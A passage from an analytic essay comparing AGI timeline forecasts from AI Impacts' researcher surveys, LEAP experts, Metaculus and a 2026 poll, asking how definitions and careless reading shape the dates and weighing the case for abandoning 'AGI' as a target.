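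Metaculus's date for general AI and the LEAP experts' date are 20 years apart, and we can't tell how much of that gap is due to the definitions and how much to the forecasters. LEAP's definition is stricter about office work and needs a panel to agree, but Metaculus users may also expect faster progress. Asking the LEAP experts the Metaculus question would help to separate the two effects.

### Whether forecasters read the fine print

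All these comparisons assume that people forecast the event as the question describes it. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is the strongest reason to doubt this assumption, and the LEAP results are another.

The AI researchers put HLMI in 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, even though LEAP's experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. Going by the definitions, HLMI should probably come later, because it needs excellent and cheap robots. It looks harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in most respects: it includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90 percent of them, and has to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows five times the human cost. LEAP's definition is stricter in comparing the system with the 90th-percentile professional and in requiring a commercial product that most panellists recognise.

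Differences between respondents could explain some of this, as could the delay before a panel agrees, though eight years would be a long delay. We would also expect this result if many people respond to a general idea of very capable AI and pay little attention to words like "every" and "non-physical". The superforecaster who admitted giving a personal probability when LEAP had asked for a vote share shows that even experienced forecasters can answer a different question from the one asked.

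A poll from October 2026 raises a similar doubt. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. In total, 66 percent thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, a far earlier forecast than the LEAP experts gave.

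The looser definition probably explains much of the difference, since "a wide range" of tasks is much less demanding than every office occupation. But 52.4 percent of the same researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent said both that it needs one and that AGI will arrive within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind for one question than for the other. The poll is small, so it is weak evidence either way.

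A survey could test this by asking participants to classify a few imaginary systems before they give a date. A system that does all desk work superbly but cannot fold a shirt could meet LEAP's definition but would fail the one for HLMI. A system that does every job well but at ten times the cost of a person would fail both. The researchers could then compare the dates from people who classified the systems correctly with those from everyone else. Careful reading would not matter much if the two groups gave the same dates, but if they differed, the published median would partly reflect a misunderstanding of the definition.

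Until someone runs such a test, a date from a survey is best treated as a forecast for roughly the kind of AI the question's title suggests.

### The case for dropping AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should abandon AGI as a target because the term makes it harder to choose good goals. They say it creates an "illusion of consensus", because people who say they are working towards AGI can want very different things. It also lets researchers postpone hard decisions about what a system is for, by assuming that a general one will do everything. They want researchers to state specific goals and accept that several different ones may be worth pursuing.

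This argument is about the goals of research, but it applies to forecasts too. A hospital that plans its staffing needs to know when AI will read scans reliably and when it will handle night-time calls. It can't learn either from a date for AGI. And if a small change of wording can move that date by 69 years, the date seems too sensitive to wording to guide any decision.

A flawed target still allows comparison over time, as long as the wording stays the same. The HLMI question may well produce dates that are too early or too late, but if the error is about the same in every survey, the change between surveys shows how opinion has moved. In 2016 the 50 percent date was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Nobody could have measured that change if AI Impacts had adopted a better definition each time.

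This reply is good but has limits, because the two forecasts haven't always moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Since 2022, both have moved earlier. The sample also changed, from authors at two venues in 2022 to authors at six in 2023, although researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

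Answers to specific questions have been much steadier. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and building a payment website. The expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Meanwhile, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Some of this difference is expected because distant dates have more room to move. But a forecaster who saw only the HLMI date would think that researchers had completely changed their minds in a year, when their expectations for particular tasks had hardly changed. The two kinds of question work best in the same survey, which is how AI Impacts has used them since 2016.
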